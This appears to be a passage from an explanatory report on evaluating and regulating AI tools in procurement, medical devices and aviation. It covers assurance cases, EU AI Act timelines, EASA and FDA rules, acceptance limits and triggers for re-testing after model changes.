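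The main claim also covers safety and fairness, but the published numbers measure only inconsistency. They support the narrower claim that, on 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and human reviewers were about as consistent as two human reviewers. If the evaluators can confirm that the inconsistency rate is a count of five or six tenders, they can add that the true rate for similar tenders is probably below 6%. A claim about fairness in real procurement would need results on real bids, such as whether small suppliers receive lower scores than they would from two human reviewers.

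The structure of the case is still useful because Lee and colleagues state the claim, the comparison, the limit and the evidence separately, which lets a reader find the weak steps. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing doubts about such steps into the assurance case as "defeaters", which the developers have to refute or accept as remaining risks before the case is finished. One defeater here would be that the sample is too small for the 5% limit.

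### What authorities ask for

EU rules for medical devices start from risk rather than accuracy. As Haimerl and Reich explain, a manufacturer must decide early in development which combinations of probability and severity are acceptable, which are unacceptable and which need further investigation. It must then reduce the risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and the benefits must outweigh the risks that remain. Meeting a preset limit may therefore not be enough. If recalibrating a tool would clearly prevent harm without reducing its benefits, the manufacturer would find it hard to justify not doing so.

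Neither the EU's medical-device regulation nor ISO 14971, the risk-management standard, contains specific requirements for machine learning. Haimerl and Reich note that a later guide describes the additional risks but not how to include them when evaluating a model. The manufacturer still has to choose and defend the measures.

The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, and to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Organisations that use the systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use under certain risk conditions.

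Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services
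- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and aviation equipment

Until then, a supplier can say that it has tested a tool against the future requirements, but that claim describes only the supplier's own preparations.

The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely to assist users or make a service more efficient do not qualify. A taxiing alert meant to prevent runway incursions would have a safety function, whereas software meant only to suggest the quickest taxi route would not. The provider's description of a tool's purpose can therefore affect which duties apply, and an evaluator should compare that description with how staff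 use the tool.

AI in medical devices remains high-risk under the AI Act and subject to the device rules, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The European Commission can limit a duty under the Act if the device rules already cover it to the same standard.

A tool can also comply with the Act without being certified. Yorke points out that for many of the listed stand-alone uses, providers assess their own systems. These providers may lawfully declare that their tools conform, but a buyer shouldn't assume that an independent body has examined the tools.

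In aviation, EASA expects verification, robustness tests and a link to the safety assessment. It also expects performance monitoring, control over changes to the system's configuration and a workable role for the people involved. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency's November 2025 proposal would allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

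Applicants can use EASA's 2024 concept paper until formal rules exist, and EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. But the paper states that it is not yet definitive guidance and gives no assurance of final approval. A supplier that describes a tool as "developed in line with EASA's concept paper" is therefore describing the method it used, and shouldn't present this as EASA approval.

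The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices when the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. This includes being as safe and effective as the earlier device for the same intended use, so the value of clearance depends on how good the earlier device is. US law also excludes some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool without FDA clearance therefore hasn't necessarily failed a review.

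### Who chooses the measures and limits

These regimes cover process at length but seldom set a maximum miss rate. Yorke analysed 37 documents on AI in public services that were current in October 2026, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU bodies. Both groups call for testing before use, monitoring, retesting after changes and human review where the stakes are high, but they let providers and public bodies choose most of the measures and acceptance limits.

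In a UK testing framework, Yorke found one illustrative threshold, under which reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Without a sample size, meeting this threshold can mean very different things. If reviewers accept 41 of 50 outputs, the measured rate is 82%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. The threshold also counts a clumsy sentence and a dangerous recommendation equally if reviewers reject both.

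On stability, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, and a guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt more than once, but neither sets a figure for how often the answers should agree. The UK documents also seldom specify what should happen after a tool fails a check.

Yorke's analysis covers only written requirements, so it can't show what organisations do in practice, and it leaves out national guidance from EU member states. Yorke coded the documents with help from AI and checked every entry, but reports no comparison with a second human coder. Readers can still easily verify the main finding by reading the AI Act's testing article, which contains no numerical limit.

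This flexibility is justified because the relative harm of misses and false alarms varies so much between uses that a single legal limit on misses would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Providers and users also usually know more about the task than legislators do. A fixed list of measures could become outdated, or encourage developers to improve the listed numbers while neglecting everything else.

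The drawback is that buyers can't easily compare tools. One supplier may report an AUROC for all patients and another the miss rate for patients on a ward, each with a limit that its own tool meets. Kim and colleagues argue that a standard process would set consistent expectations and make systems comparable. They add that many organisations can't afford to design their own process. A small hospital that has to design its own evaluation may end up accepting the supplier's instead.

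Authorities can resolve most of the conflict by standardising what suppliers report and letting the limits vary with the use. Every supplier could report the number of events and non-events, the misses and false alarms at the threshold in use, a calibration plot if the tool gives probabilities, and a list of excluded cases. A hospital could then apply its own limits and its own relative weights for misses and false alarms. Yorke proposes a similar short record that would also name the model version, the person responsible for the assessment, the rule for human review and any untested properties, but hasn't tested whether such a record improves decisions.

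Common limits make more sense where the harm is the same everywhere. An aircraft passenger should have the same protection at every airport, and aviation authorities already set tolerable failure rates by severity. For most clinical tools, the organisation that uses the tool should set the limit, as it does the cost ratio. It should also let an independent reviewer challenge its reasons.

### What should trigger a new evaluation

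A test result applies to one version of a tool in one setting. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make any declaration of assurance conditional on continued checks, at regular intervals or after particular events. The evaluator can decide in advance which changes will require which tests.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New decision threshold | Misses, false alarms and cost from the stored scores, and the effect on workload |
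| New model version, prompt or setting | All the main measures, and the share of cases sent for human review |
| New hospital, patient group or record system | All the main measures on local cases |
| New staffing or procedures | The test of people working with the tool |
| Serious incident, or a monitored result outside its limit | The parts of the assurance case that the incident contradicts, with use suspended if patients may be in danger |

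An evaluator can often save money by testing a new model version on the stored inputs from the earlier test. This is valid only if the developers didn't use those inputs to improve the new version. If they did, the evaluator needs new cases, and a guarantee based on 15,000 failure-free trials requires another 15,000 trials without failure.

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers support claims about an updated system by showing that they followed a controlled update process, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that monitored results remain within limits set in advance. The test for a significant decline is too weak on its own. If the old version failed in 6 of 200 cases and the new one in 12 of another 200, the failure rate would have doubled, but the difference would not be statistically significant. Developers should instead have to show that any increase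 in the failure rate is smaller than a stated margin. A small test would then make the claim harder to support instead of easier.

Organisations that rent a language model may not know when it changes. Lee and colleagues note that the owner of a system often has no control over updates to a model that another company maintains. The contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, access to a fixed version. The organisation can also run the same set of test cases every week and investigate when the answers change by more than they normally do between identical runs.

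Repeating every test after every small correction would be expensive and could discourage developers from fixing faults. As a compromise, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a medical device manufacturer ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new submission. For a sepsis tool, the plan could permit yearly recalibration on recent patients, as long as the miss rate on new test cases stays below a stated limit. A change outside the plan, such as using the tool for children after testing it only on adults, could still require a new review.
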